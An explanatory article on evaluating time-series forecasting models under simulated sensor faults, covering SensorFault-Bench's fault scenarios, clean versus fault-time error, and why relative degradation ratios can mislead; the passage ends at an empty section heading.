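# Why clean forecasting error can misrank models under sensor faults

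## Forecasting from sensors and choosing models by clean error

Time-series forecasting estimates a quantity's future values from its past values. Grid operators use it to forecast wind power, and road agencies use it to forecast traffic. The past values usually come from sensors, which drift, freeze, pick up noise or drop out. Yet people tend to choose a forecasting model by comparing candidates on intact test data and taking the one with the smallest error. This comparison misranks the candidates if another one would do better when the inputs are faulty.

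### A forecasting task

Forecasting a wind turbine's power output is a typical case. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) used almost three years of records from one turbine at the Penmanshiel wind farm as part of SensorFault-Bench, their benchmark (a fixed set of data and rules for comparing models). They averaged the turbine's ten-minute measurements into 25,867 hourly values for each of 65 *channels*, the series that its instruments and control system record. A model receives the latest 96 hours of all 65 channels, a total of 6,240 values that includes past power output, and forecasts the power for each of the next six hours. The 96 hours are the *input window*, the six hours are the *horizon*, and power is the *target*.

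Other tasks have the same form but differ in size. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), which describes a benchmark built on live data streams, uses L for the number of past observations a model receives and H for the number of future values it predicts. In the Traffic task of SensorFault-Bench, the channels are hourly road-occupancy readings from 862 freeway sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. Every channel is also a target and H is 96, so each forecast contains 82,752 numbers.

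Windmann and colleagues split each record in time order. The first 60% is the training set, used to fit a model's weights. The next 20% is the validation set, used to choose between versions of a model, and the last 20% is the test set, used for the final score. For the turbine, this gives about 21 months of training data and seven months each of validation and test data. The order matters because consecutive hours are similar. A random split would put neighbours of nearly every test hour in the training set, and the test error would be lower than the error in real use, where the future is unknown.

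### Mean squared error in standardised units

The turbine's channels are measured in different units, such as kilowatts, degrees and metres per second. To put them on one scale, Windmann and colleagues subtract the channel's training-set mean from each reading and divide by the channel's standard deviation, the typical distance from that mean. A value of 1 in these standardised units is one standard deviation above the training mean, whatever the channel measures.

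Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between forecasts ŷ and actual values y:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (ŷ − y)²

Suppose that a turbine averaged 600 kW over the training period with a standard deviation of 500 kW, and that a model made these three forecasts:

| Hour | Actual power | Forecast | Error | Standardised error | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850 kW | 800 kW | −50 kW | −0.1 | 0.01 |
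| 2 | 1,100 kW | 900 kW | −200 kW | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 350 kW | 450 kW | +100 kW | +0.2 | 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.21, so the MSE is 0.07. Three quarters of it comes from the second hour. Squaring makes one 200 kW miss count as much as sixteen 50 kW misses, so a fault that causes a few very bad forecasts can dominate the average.

A forecaster that always predicts the training mean, which is 0 in standardised units, is a useful reference point. Its MSE on the training set is exactly 1, because it equals the training variance, which standardising sets to 1. On test data, the MSE stays near 1 only if the test period resembles the training period. If the test data have variance v and their mean is m standard deviations from the training mean, the MSE is v + m². A windier season that raises average power by half a standard deviation adds 0.25 to the error.

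For comparison, a forecaster that repeats the last observed hour scored 0.389 on the turbine's test data. A naive forecaster scored 0.021 on a different task, six-hour forecasts of the oil temperature in an electricity transformer. Standardised units make channels comparable, but tasks still differ in difficulty, so errors from different tasks should not be compared directly.

The *clean error*, written MSE_c, is the MSE on test data whose inputs have no injected fault. Windmann and colleagues also call it nominal error. The clean data still contain some filled-in values. Windmann and colleagues filled gaps of up to 13 hours and 20 minutes in the Penmanshiel power record with the last available reading, and values missing from the source make up 0.22% of the power values that a model has to forecast in the test windows.

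### The models

SensorFault-Bench compares one forecaster from each of seven families:

- Naive forecasters repeat the past, either the last value or the values from the same hours of the previous day.
- Linear models, such as DLinear, compute each future value as a weighted sum of past values.
- Recurrent networks step through the window hour by hour and update an internal state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) are the common designs, and SensorFault-Bench uses a GRU.
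- Convolutional networks, such as ModernTCN, slide learned filters along the window to pick out local shapes.
- MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), such as TSMixer, pass the window through layers of weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions in between.
- Transformers, such as PatchTST, cut the series into short pieces and compute how much weight each piece should have in processing the others.
- Zero-shot foundation models, such as Chronos-2, come already trained on a large and mixed collection of series.

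A foundation model can forecast an unfamiliar series *zero-shot*, using only the input window and no further training. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) compares this ability with that of language models, which can take on new kinds of task. Time-series models extend to new series, domains and horizons, but their task is still forecasting.

### How sensors fail

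A *sensor fault* is a measurement or transmission failure that changes the recorded input but not the physical process. If ice slows the anemometer on a turbine, the recorded wind speed falls even though the wind has not changed.

In *Sensing the Unknowns* (2024), Attarha and Förster collected definitions and causes of six common sensor faults: offset, drift, gain error, noise, spikes and stuck readings. Data can also go missing on the way from the sensor or arrive with the wrong timestamp. PVAnalytics' *PV Fleets QA Process*, a procedure for checking solar-power data, includes a test for time shifts caused by clock drift or a wrong time zone.

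| Fault | What the record looks like | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | Every reading too high or too low by the same amount | Poor calibration, ageing material, heat |
| Drift | An offset that grows with time | Ageing, chemical exposure, vibration |
| Gain error | The right shape, with swings too large or too small | Wiring problems, ageing, interference |
| Noise | More scatter than usual | Interference, ageing, low supply voltage |
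| Spike | A brief reading far from its neighbours | Unstable contact, voltage changes |
| Stuck reading | The same value over and over | Power failure, disconnected wires |
| Gap | No readings | Transmission and synchronisation delays |
| Clock error | Plausible values at the wrong times | Clock drift, wrong time zone |

Real faults do not always match a single row of the table. Attarha and Förster show one example, the output of an aged humidity sensor, and point out that one cause, such as dirt on the sensor, can produce several faults at once.

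The best field counts of sensor faults are fairly old. Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, in *Sensor Faults* (2010), searched data from four sensor networks from the early and mid-2000s for spikes, noise and constant readings. On a lake in California, a broken analog-to-digital converter made a buoy report chlorophyll levels four to five times the true ones. At a laboratory in Berkeley, 54 battery-powered nodes recorded temperature. In the last days of the deployment, their batteries could no longer supply enough voltage, and readings across the network became noisy or constant at almost the same time.

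The frequency of such faults depends heavily on the installation. In six months of temperature data from 64 weather stations, Sharma and colleagues found spikes in about 0.01% of samples and no noise or constant faults. In another deployment, close to 20% of samples were faulty. Sharma and colleagues did not count missing data or calibration errors. Missing data could be far more common than the faults they counted. The Berkeley network, for example, delivered only about half of its scheduled samples. Calibration errors are hard to detect without a trusted reference, because a thermometer with a constant offset still shows a normal daily cycle.

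More recent figures are available for road sensors, though only for equipment as a whole. Caltrans' *District 05 Mobility Performance Report* (2025) reports that 3.9% of freeway loop detectors on California's central coast were out of operation in mid-2025. (Caltrans is the state's transportation department, and the Traffic data come from its sensors in a different region.) Statewide, only 74% of freeway detectors were working and in good condition in August 2019, according to Caltrans' *‘Signals, Signs and Sensors’ High on Fix-It List*. The two figures differ at least partly because Caltrans also rates equipment as poor when it has outlived its expected service life. Caltrans' *2026 Performance Benchmark Report Preview* (2026) rates 20.0% of traffic-management equipment as poor in 2025, but that figure has the same limitation and covers more than sensors. None of these percentages measures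 the share of time for which a forecasting model would receive faulty input.

That share can be much larger than the fault rate of a single sensor. If each of the turbine's 65 channels were faulty 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be faulty 48% of the time. Independence is a rough assumption, as the Berkeley batteries show. When faults share a cause, they occur less often than this calculation suggests but affect many channels together. With a 96-hour window and a new forecast every hour, each faulty hour also stays in the input for 96 consecutive forecasts.

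### How people choose a model

Within a project, people usually choose a model by its performance on a validation set. For each trained architecture and dataset, Windmann and colleagues randomly sampled up to 40 combinations of settings, trained a model with each, and kept the one that did best on clean validation data. They deliberately left faulty data out of this choice because a user seldom knows beforehand which fault will occur or how severe it will be.

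Public leaderboards compare models across projects. A current example is TIME, which Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built from 50 datasets and 98 forecasting tasks in *It's TIME*. They chose data that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, so that foundation models were unlikely to have been trained on the test series. The benchmark steps through each test period in non-overlapping windows, scores every forecast and combines the scores into a ranking. Such leaderboards often divide a model's error by that of a seasonal naive forecaster, while SensorFault-Bench uses standardised MSE. In both cases, a lower average error on held-out data earns a higher rank.

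Qiao and colleagues also excluded series with too many missing values, flagged those that hardly change, and replaced extreme values with the previous valid reading. Their filter treats a value as an error when it lies more than nine interquartile ranges from the local median (the interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the values). This cleaning makes sense for a test of forecasting skill, because errors measured against corrupted targets don't show which forecast is better. But it also removes from the inputs many of the spikes, gaps and frozen channels that a model may receive in service.

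Like other forecasting benchmarks, TIME scores models on clean data. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark of faulty inputs, traces forecasting benchmarks from the M3 and M4 competitions to the recent boards GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. It finds that each generation refined how average error on clean data is measured, but hardly anyone asked whether that error predicts reliability in use.

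Papers that introduce new models then report these ranks. *$t_0$* (2026) places the first version of a new foundation model 11th of 17 released zero-shot models on GIFT-Eval, 12th of 20 on fev-bench and 8th of 12 on TIME. It also reports the gaps in score, which are small. The successor version trails the leader on GIFT-Eval by 4.0% in a standard score for probabilistic forecasts.

Differences that small may be unreliable even before any sensor fails. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) calculated the smallest difference that can be reliably detected on a leaderboard, given how few independent datasets it rests on. GIFT-Eval lists 128 entries in strict order by their average rank over 97 configurations of 28 datasets. The smallest detectable difference is about 6.8 rank places, but neighbouring entries are typically 0.91 apart and the top ten spans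 11.0, so much of the order near the top could be due to chance.

Two models with nearly equal clean errors may well swap ranks on faulty data, but they would probably also swap on a new set of clean data, and a user loses little by picking either one. The more important question for misranking is whether a model that is clearly more accurate on intact inputs remains more accurate when the inputs are faulty.

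## How error under sensor faults is measured

Real faults are hard to use for testing because their size and timing differ between installations and the correct reading is usually lost. Windmann and colleagues instead add simulated faults to intact test data, so every model is tested on the same kinds of fault at the same strengths, and the true outcome is still known.

### From a trained model to a score

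For one model on one dataset, the SensorFault-Bench procedure has seven steps:

1. Take the version of the model that did best on clean validation data. Its weights stay fixed from here on.
2. Draw 10,000 windows at random from the test period. The same window may come up more than once.
3. Forecast from each intact window and average the squared errors. This gives the clean error.
4. Pick one fault scenario, such as Noise. For each window, draw a severity at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and draw whatever else the scenario leaves to chance, such as the channels it hits.
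5. Apply the fault to the input, forecast again, and compare the forecast with the same recorded future as before. The average over the 10,000 windows is the fault-time error for that scenario.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the other seven scenarios, with new random draws each time.
7. Take the largest of the eight results.

A full run needs 90,000 forecasts, 10,000 from clean input and 80,000 from faulty input. The forecasts in every scenario start from the same windows, so any change in error comes from the fault and not from some windows being easier to forecast.

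The turbine's test period contains only about 5,100 different windows, so a typical window is used twice, each time with a different fault. Two windows that share 95 of their 96 hours can also have very different faults. This sampling is fine for estimating average error, but it doesn't show how successive forecasts change while one sensor stays broken for a week.

### The eight fault scenarios

Each scenario has a setting θ that determines the size of the fault. Severity s moves it in a straight line from a harmless value θ₀ to the strongest tested value θ₁:

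θ(s) = θ₀ + s(θ₁ − θ₀)

For Attenuation, the factor θ equals 1 − 0.75s, so it falls from 1 to 0.25 as s rises from 0 to 1. In the table, x is a reading in standardised units, and the window covers 96 hours.

| Scenario | Faulty reading at severity s | Hours changed | Strongest setting (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | x + 0.75s | All | 0.75 standard deviations too high |
| Attenuation | (1 − 0.75s)x | All | A quarter of the signal remains |
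| Noise | x + sZ, with a new standard normal Z for each reading | All | Noise with a standard deviation of 1 |
| Spike | x + 7.5s | One per channel | 7.5 standard deviations too high |
| TimeStretch | Record replayed more slowly, ρ = 1 + 4s | 48 in a row | One fifth of normal speed |
| TimeCompress | Record replayed faster, ρ = 1 − 0.9s | 48 in a row | Ten times normal speed |
| StuckSensor | Last reading before the fault, repeated | 95s, rounded up | Frozen for 95 hours |
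| MissingData | Last reading before the gap, repeated in all channels | 47.5s, rounded up | Gap of 48 hours |

In SensorFault-Bench, Drift is a positive offset that stays constant throughout the window. The name is slightly misleading because a drift usually grows with time. *Supported Fault Types & Mathematical Background*, the documentation of another fault-injection tool, uses the word only for a linear ramp and calls a constant error an offset. However, a slow enough real drift would look much the same as an offset over 96 hours.

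Attenuation acts on standardised readings, so it pulls them towards the training mean rather than physical zero. If a thermometer has a training mean of 15°C and should show 25°C, attenuation at full severity cuts the standardised reading to a quarter, and the thermometer shows 17.5°C. A real gain error that cut the raw signal to a quarter would make it show 6.25°C.

In the two timing scenarios, let a be the first hour that the fault changes. The i-th changed hour receives the original value from hour a − 1 + i/ρ, linearly interpolated between hourly readings. At ρ = 5, the 48 changed hours cover less than ten hours of real data, and then the record jumps back to the correct time. At ρ = 0.1, each step advances ten hours, so the replay soon reaches the end of the window and repeats its last reading. Windmann and colleagues calculate that these repeats fill 29% of the compressed stretch on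 average and 86% at full severity, so a strong TimeCompress fault behaves largely like a frozen sensor.

Suppose, for example, that one channel reads 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and that its training data had a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 20. In this five-reading window, the TimeStretch scenario changes three readings and the StuckSensor scenario changes up to four.

| Scenario | Severity 0.5 | Severity 1 |
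|---|---|---|
| Drift | 17.5, 27.5, 37.5, 47.5, 57.5 | 25, 35, 45, 55, 65 |
| Attenuation | 17.5, 23.75, 30, 36.25, 42.5 | 25, 27.5, 30, 32.5, 35 |
| TimeStretch, from the third reading | 10, 20, 23.3, 26.7, 30 | 10, 20, 22, 24, 26 |
| StuckSensor, from the third reading (s = 0.5) or the second (s = 1) | 10, 20, 20, 20, 50 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 |

At severity 0.5, the stuck sensor has recovered by the last reading, which is typical of the benchmark. A frozen stretch starts at a random hour but must fit inside the window, so it seldom reaches the end. A faulty StuckSensor channel is still frozen at the latest hour in about 5% of cases. MissingData also mostly represents outages that are already over. A 48-hour gap has 48 possible starting hours, and only one of them leaves the latest hour missing. In a real 48-hour outage with hourly forecasts, 143 forecasts would use data from the outage,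 and 48 of those would be made during it, with no current reading. Drift, Attenuation and Noise, by contrast, always change the latest reading of the channels they affect.

In both freezing scenarios, the model receives ordinary-looking numbers and no signal that anything is wrong. Live systems commonly fill a gap with the last valid reading, but some forecasters can also accept a mask that marks missing values. SensorFault-Bench does not test that ability.

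Windmann and colleagues based some of their strongest settings loosely on published fault sizes. For example, the aerospace literature reports gain factors of 0.3 to 0.7, and Sharma and colleagues injected noise at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times the local standard deviation. The timing settings are not based on published fault sizes. None of the settings is an estimate of how strong faults usually are in service, and severity 0.5 may be a mild fault for one kind of sensor and an extreme one for another.

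### Severity and the number of faulty channels

MissingData always hits every channel. In the other seven scenarios, severity also determines how many channels the fault hits. For a dataset with m continuous channels and any severity above 0, the number is

k(s) = 1 + ⌊s(⌈m/2⌉ − 1)⌋

where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. The turbine has 65 continuous channels, so the mildest faults hit one channel, faults of severity 0.5 hit 17, and the strongest hit 33. The procedure picks the channels at random.

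Total disturbance therefore grows faster than severity. A turbine Drift of severity 0.5 is half as large as the strongest one and hits about half as many channels, so the offsets add up to about a quarter of the maximum. The scores depend on the rule for how many channels a fault hits, which also works out differently for small and large datasets. A third of faults hit only one channel on ETTh1, the transformer dataset, which has seven channels, but hardly any do on Traffic, which has 862.

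These rules can be checked by hand for the forecaster that repeats the last hour of turbine power, because its forecast depends only on the latest power reading. Noise on the power channel adds random error with variance s², which raises the expected squared error by the same amount. Noise hits that channel with probability k(s)/65, so the expected increase is s² × k(s)/65, which averages 0.126 over all severities. This should raise the error from its clean value of 0.389 to about 0.515, and Windmann and colleagues measured 0.514.

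The same calculation for Drift gives a rise of only about 0.07, provided that the forecaster's clean errors average to zero. Noise does more damage here because its strongest setting is 1, while Drift's is 0.75. If both went up to 1, they would do equal damage to this forecaster. So which fault counts as the worst depends partly on the upper limits chosen for the benchmark.

### Why the target stays intact

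The simulated faults change the model's input but not the target, because an operator needs to know the turbine's real output. Suppose the power sensor freezes at 600 kW while the real output climbs to 1,100 kW. If the frozen record were the target, a model that repeated 600 kW would have no error, and one that correctly forecast the climb would have a large error. TS-Fault, by Zhao and colleagues, also scores a model against the true future values, never on how well it predicts the corruption.

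The rule leaves out some situations that occur in practice, such as a target sensor that stays broken. A SensorFault-Bench fault can affect past power readings, but it ends where the forecast begins, because the recorded future is intact. A real power meter that stays faulty also corrupts the readings later used to check the forecast, so measuring the true error would require a second meter or another trusted reference.

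Faults that feed back through a controller are even harder to score. If the turbine's controller reacts to an iced anemometer's low reading by changing the blade angle, real output changes too, so the recorded future no longer shows what would have happened under the fault. Cascades, in which one failure sets off others, raise the same problem when they alter the process. Windmann and colleagues leave these cases out because scoring them would require a detailed simulator of the physical system. They also inject one fault at a time, so the scores do not cover combinations such as a noisy sensor during a network outage.

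### Fault-time error and degradation

These runs produce the following measures for a model. The letter p stands for one fault scenario.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Clean error, MSE_c | Mean squared error with intact inputs |
| Fault-time error, MSE_p | Mean squared error with fault p in the inputs, averaged over severities |
| Error increase, G | MSE_p − MSE_c |
| Degradation, D_p | MSE_p / MSE_c |
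| Worst-scenario degradation, D_w | Largest D_p over the eight scenarios |
| Worst-scenario fault-time error, MSE_w | Largest MSE_p over the eight scenarios |

For the last-value forecaster under Noise, the error increase is 0.125 and the degradation is 1.32, so its error is 32% higher than on clean data. A degradation of 1 means no change, and a value below 1 would mean the fault improved the forecasts.

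For any one model, D_w and MSE_w come from the same scenario. Each of the eight degradations is a fault-time error divided by the model's clean error, and dividing all eight errors by the same positive number does not change which is largest. The worst scenario can differ between models because they rely on different parts of the input. On the turbine data, it is Noise for the last-value forecaster and Drift for the GRU.

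This affects how to read a comparison. Here are two invented models, with degradation in brackets and the five milder scenarios left out:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Noise | 0.45 (1.50) | 0.44 (1.10) |
| Drift | 0.36 (1.20) | 0.42 (1.05) |
| StuckSensor | 0.33 (1.10) | 0.52 (1.30) |

Model A's worst fault-time error is 0.45, in the Noise scenario, and model B's is 0.52, in the StuckSensor scenario. Model A therefore has the lower worst-scenario error, although its degradation is higher. But at a site where noise is the only real problem, model B is very slightly better. Windmann and colleagues therefore recommend comparing errors within a single scenario when the decision concerns a particular fault.

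The benchmark uses the maximum degradation over the eight scenarios because an average can hide a serious weakness. A model with a degradation of 1 in seven scenarios and 3 in the eighth has a mean of only 1.25. A plain mean also treats all eight faults as equally common, and the benchmark has no data on how common they are. The maximum doesn't require weighting faults by frequency, but a fault that never occurs at a particular site can determine the whole score.

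Within a scenario, by contrast, they average error over severities. Testing only the strongest faults would make the result depend heavily on the maximum severity and would not distinguish a model that gets worse gradually from one that already fails under mild faults.

### Three meanings of worst case

In MSE_w, "worst" refers to the type of fault. Other work uses "worst case" for the most harmful setting of one type of fault, or for the most harmful change an adversary could make to the input. The last-value forecaster, which has a clean error of 0.389 on the turbine data, shows how much these can differ.

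| Worst case | What the maximum runs over | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst scenario | Eight types of fault, each averaged over severity | 0.51 |
| Worst setting | All severities of one type, here Noise | 0.90 |
| Worst perturbation | Any change of up to one standard deviation per reading, chosen separately for each window | 1.39 to 2.64 |

The 0.51 was measured, and the other values are calculated from the forecaster's simple rule. At full severity, Noise affects the power channel in 33 of 65 cases and then adds 1 to the squared error, which gives 0.90. An adversary would always change the latest power reading, in whichever direction makes the forecast worse. The result depends on how the forecaster's clean errors are distributed, but it must lie between 1.39 and 2.64.

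The worst-scenario score suits a first comparison of models and shows which type of fault hurts each one most. It is not an upper limit on error, because it averages over fault severity and mild faults pull the average down. A model with an error of 0.3 up to severity 0.8 and 2.3 above it averages 0.7, the same as a model with a steady error of 0.7. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, which matters to an operator who has to avoid very large errors. Windmann and colleagues say that their scores cannot be used to certify safety or set operating limits.

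Zhao and colleagues define a fault family as all versions of one failure mechanism, each set by parameters such as size or duration. Their worst-case risk is the error under the most harmful parameters. They also calculate an average risk, which weights the error under each set of parameters by how likely they assume that set is. They use the average as the summary for comparing models because it depends less on the exact choice of parameters.

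The worst-case figure is an upper limit on the expected error for a whole family, which an average cannot provide. But the limit holds only for the range of parameters the tester allowed, and it may come from a setting that rarely occurs. It also depends on what counts as a parameter. If the choice of channel counts, the worst-case Noise fault always affects past power, and the last-value forecaster's error is 1.39 instead of 0.90.

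**Worst perturbation.** Research on adversarial attacks drops the fault mechanism and allows any change within a set limit. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) gives the standard definition of adversarial risk, which in the notation of forecasting is

average over windows of [ max over allowed changes δ of error(f(x + δ), y) ]

The maximum is inside the average, so every window gets the change that increases its error the most. SensorFault-Bench takes the maximum outside the average, and what happens to each window is random.

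Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six foundation models in this way. They limited the share of readings the attacker could change and the size of each change. In their strongest setting, the attacker knows the model's weights. A search procedure repeatedly shifts the readings to increase the error and cuts the changes back whenever they exceed the limit. It measures error as the distance from the model's own clean forecast, since an attacker cannot know the future. Very small changes were enough to reverse a forecast's trend or shift its level. By default, the attacks changed the most recent readings, which had proved the most vulnerable. The gaps in SensorFault-Bench seldom reach these readings.

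Such results matter if someone might tamper with the data. They are much weaker evidence about broken sensors, whose errors are not chosen to do the most damage. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, set out to explain why the same image classifiers withstand random noise fairly well but fail under tiny worst-case changes. A forecasting model that is easy to attack could likewise be quite stable under ordinary noise.

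*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that existing attack methods may give the same hour a different false value in each overlapping window that contains it. Nobody could do this by altering the recorded data, because every window would then contain the same altered value.

In principle, finding the exact worst perturbation within a limit would also put an upper bound on the harm from every sensor fault within that limit. But a search may miss the worst perturbation, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that a model is robust. The limit is also hard to choose, because a small one excludes a Spike of 7.5 standard deviations, while one wide enough to include it would let the adversary change every reading by that much. Windmann and colleagues leave adversarial attacks out of their scores for a different reason, which is that an attack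 is built against a particular model, whereas their faults follow fixed rules that do not depend on the model under test.

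## Relative degradation and absolute error

Degradation and fault-time error can rank the same two models in opposite orders. On the Traffic data, the model that degrades more has about half the other's error under the same fault. Degradation is measured relative to clean error, so it can be low either because the fault does little harm or because the clean error was already large.

### The algebra of the ratio

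Fault-time error is the clean error plus the error increase G, so

D = MSE_p / MSE_c = (MSE_c + G) / MSE_c = 1 + G / MSE_c

If a fault adds the same amount to the errors of two models, the more accurate one therefore gets the worse ratio. Here the fault adds 0.10 to the errors of two invented models:

| | Clean error | Fault-time error | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
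| Model B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

Model A's error is 0.20 lower with or without the fault, but model B has the better degradation. For model B to become the better forecaster under the fault, model A would have to lose its whole head start:

G_A − G_B > MSE_c(B) − MSE_c(A)

Written as ratios, the same condition is D_A / D_B > MSE_c(B) / MSE_c(A). Model A has half the clean error of model B, so its degradation would have to be more than twice model B's, or above 2.5.

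The extreme case is a forecaster that always predicts the training mean. No input fault can change its forecasts, so G is 0 and its degradation is a perfect 1 in every scenario, although its error of about 1 makes it nearly useless.

A trained model can have low relative degradation and still have a high error under faults. On ETTh1, a dataset of electricity transformer readings, the GRU has the lowest worst-scenario degradation of the seven models that Windmann and colleagues compared, at 1.064. It also has the highest clean error, 0.664, which is worse than the 0.634 of a forecaster that repeats the previous day. DLinear has a higher degradation, 1.251, but its error under faults is 0.548, compared with 0.707 for the GRU. These figures are consistent with a GRU that makes little use of recent readings, though they don't prove it.

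The difficulty of the task matters too. Suppose that the target contains a random part with variance σ² that nothing in the input helps to predict. This part adds σ² to every model's clean error and to its fault-time error, so it cancels out of G but stays in the denominator of D. For a model whose avoidable error is 0.02 and a fault that adds 0.10, the result is:

| Unpredictable variance σ² | Clean error | Fault-time error | Degradation |
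|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 6.00 |
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The fault adds the same amount of error in all four rows, but every model's ratio looks small on a hard task and large on an easy one. Subtracting σ² from both errors would correct this, although σ² is unknown for real data.

### PatchTST and the seasonal naive forecaster

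Windmann and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two measures on the Traffic task with PatchTST and the seasonal naive forecaster, which repeats the previous day. The same type of fault, MissingData, is the worst scenario for both models.

| | PatchTST | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.453 | 1.270 |
| Worst-scenario fault-time error | 0.759 | 1.537 |
| Error increase | 0.306 | 0.267 |
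| Worst-scenario degradation | 1.676 | 1.210 |

The fault raises PatchTST's error by 68% and the naive forecaster's by 21%. The absolute increases are fairly close, so much of the difference in percentages comes from PatchTST's lower clean error. PatchTST's error is 0.817 lower than the naive forecaster's on clean data and still 0.778 lower during the fault. It would have to rise to 3.39 times its clean value before the naive forecaster did equally well.

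The mean forecaster would have the least degradation of the three, with a score of 1. If the test period resembles the training period, the mean forecaster's error would be about 1, which is lower than the naive forecaster's even on clean data. PatchTST would have the worst degradation and the lowest error.

For this reason, Windmann and colleagues prioritize fault-time error for judging how large a deployed model's errors will be. They still use degradation to measure relative sensitivity, because a low fault-time error may only reflect a low clean error.

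### One dataset, four tasks

An experiment on ETTh1 shows how strongly the task affects the ratio. Windmann and colleagues repeated their comparison, forecasting either all seven channels or only the oil temperature, with a horizon of either 96 hours or 6. They kept the seven input channels, the 96 hours of history and the fault rules the same. For each task, the table gives the median across the seven models, and for degradation it also gives the range.

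| Target and horizon | Clean error | Error increase | Worst-scenario degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven channels, 96 hours | 0.475 | 0.110 | 1.25 (1.06 to 1.45) |
| All seven channels, 6 hours | 0.261 | 0.084 | 1.35 (1.19 to 1.64) |
| Oil temperature, 96 hours | 0.111 | 0.082 | 1.76 (1.40 to 1.97) |
| Oil temperature, 6 hours | 0.019 | 0.094 | 6.08 (5.60 to 7.50) |

The median clean error falls by a factor of 25 from the top row to the bottom, while the error increase stays between 0.08 and 0.11, so nearly all of the growth in relative degradation comes from dividing by a smaller clean error. Six-hour forecasts of oil temperature have the lowest fault-time errors of the four tasks, even though their ratios make them look the most dangerous. Those errors range from 0.109 to 0.160, all far below the best clean error in the original task, 0.431.

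The seven-channel and one-channel errors are only loosely comparable because they are averaged over different targets. The two oil-temperature rows do share a target, and they show the same pattern.

For the naive forecaster, the hand calculation used for Noise on the turbine data gives an expected increase of 0.127 in oil-temperature error at every forecast horizon. The measured increase was 0.129 at 96 hours, where the clean error was 0.132, and 0.139 at 6 hours, where the clean error was 0.021. These nearly equal increases therefore produced degradations of 1.97 at 96 hours and 7.50 at 6 hours.

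The choice of target also changed which fault was worst. With all seven channels as targets, the worst scenario was almost always StuckSensor or MissingData. With oil temperature alone, it was Noise or Attenuation for every model. The only exception was DLinear at six hours, for which Attenuation was worst with either target.

The GRU had the lowest relative degradation in all four tasks, and its clean error was always the highest or second highest. In three of the tasks it also had the smallest error increase, so it was less sensitive to the faults. But in the six-hour oil task, its error increase of 0.100 was the second largest, and its relative degradation was the lowest only because its clean error, 0.022, was the highest. Its error during faults in that task was the second highest.

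### Why the ratio correlates with its own denominator

Both benchmarks compare models by clean error and by degradation. Degradation is a ratio with clean error as its denominator, and a ratio tends to correlate negatively with its denominator even when the underlying quantities are unrelated. A negative correlation between clean error and degradation therefore doesn't prove that accurate models are fragile. Karl Pearson described a closely related problem in 1897, when he showed that two ratios can correlate just because they share a denominator, and called this spurious correlation.

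Four invented models are enough to show the effect. Each clean error is paired once with each error increase, so clean error and error increase are unrelated.

| Clean error | Error increase | Degradation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.50 |

The two more accurate models have an average degradation of 1.75, and the other two have an average of 1.375.

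Logarithms give the size of the effect. For positive increases,

log(D − 1) = log G − log MSE_c

If G is unrelated to clean error, the correlation between log(D − 1) and log MSE_c is −1/√(1 + k²), where k is the standard deviation of log G divided by that of log MSE_c. The correlation is −0.71 when the two spreads are equal (k = 1) and −0.32 when log G has three times the spread of log MSE_c (k = 3). The size of the artefact therefore depends on which models are compared, so there is no fixed amount to subtract.

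In TS-Fault, Zhao and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.54 between the clean accuracy of 21 models and their robustness, ranked by relative degradation. In their published averages, clean error has a rank correlation of −0.48 with the degradation ratio but only 0.04 with the error increase. More accurate models tended to have higher ratios, but their errors did not rise by larger amounts.

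Zhao and colleagues warn that a small clean error can inflate the ratio. They compare N-BEATS, a neural network built from simple layers, with FEDformer, a transformer. Faults add 21.1 to the error of N-BEATS and 23.2 to that of FEDformer, but the ratio is 54.6 for N-BEATS and 22.6 for FEDformer because N-BEATS has less than half the clean error. They rank models by the median degradation over all test configurations to limit the influence of extreme ratios. This helps, but every degradation value still has the clean error in its denominator.

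The same problem affects comparisons between datasets. TimeXer, another transformer, has a ratio of 248 on ETTh1 and 1,112 on an electricity-load dataset. Its fault-time errors on the two datasets are almost equal, at 130 and 134, so most of the gap comes from its clean errors, which are about 0.52 and 0.12. Zhao and colleagues, however, link the high ratios on the electricity data to its 321 channels.

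Differences in clean error, the denominator of the degradation ratio, don't explain all of the fragility. The three foundation models in TS-Fault have the largest absolute error increases of all 21 models, as well as the highest ratios. Windmann and colleagues provide clearer evidence from 14 versions of PatchTST, trained with different settings on Beijing air-quality data. The versions have nearly the same clean error, between 0.328 and 0.348, but their worst-scenario errors under faults range from 0.436 to 1.154. Differences in error under faults must therefore account for the range in degradation, from 1.28 to 3.46.

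Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), which rescales each input window by its own mean and standard deviation, is another such case. On Traffic, adding it to four models lowered their clean error by 0.063 on average and raised their worst-scenario fault-time error by 0.071, an absolute increase that a smaller denominator cannot explain.

### Other measures of robustness

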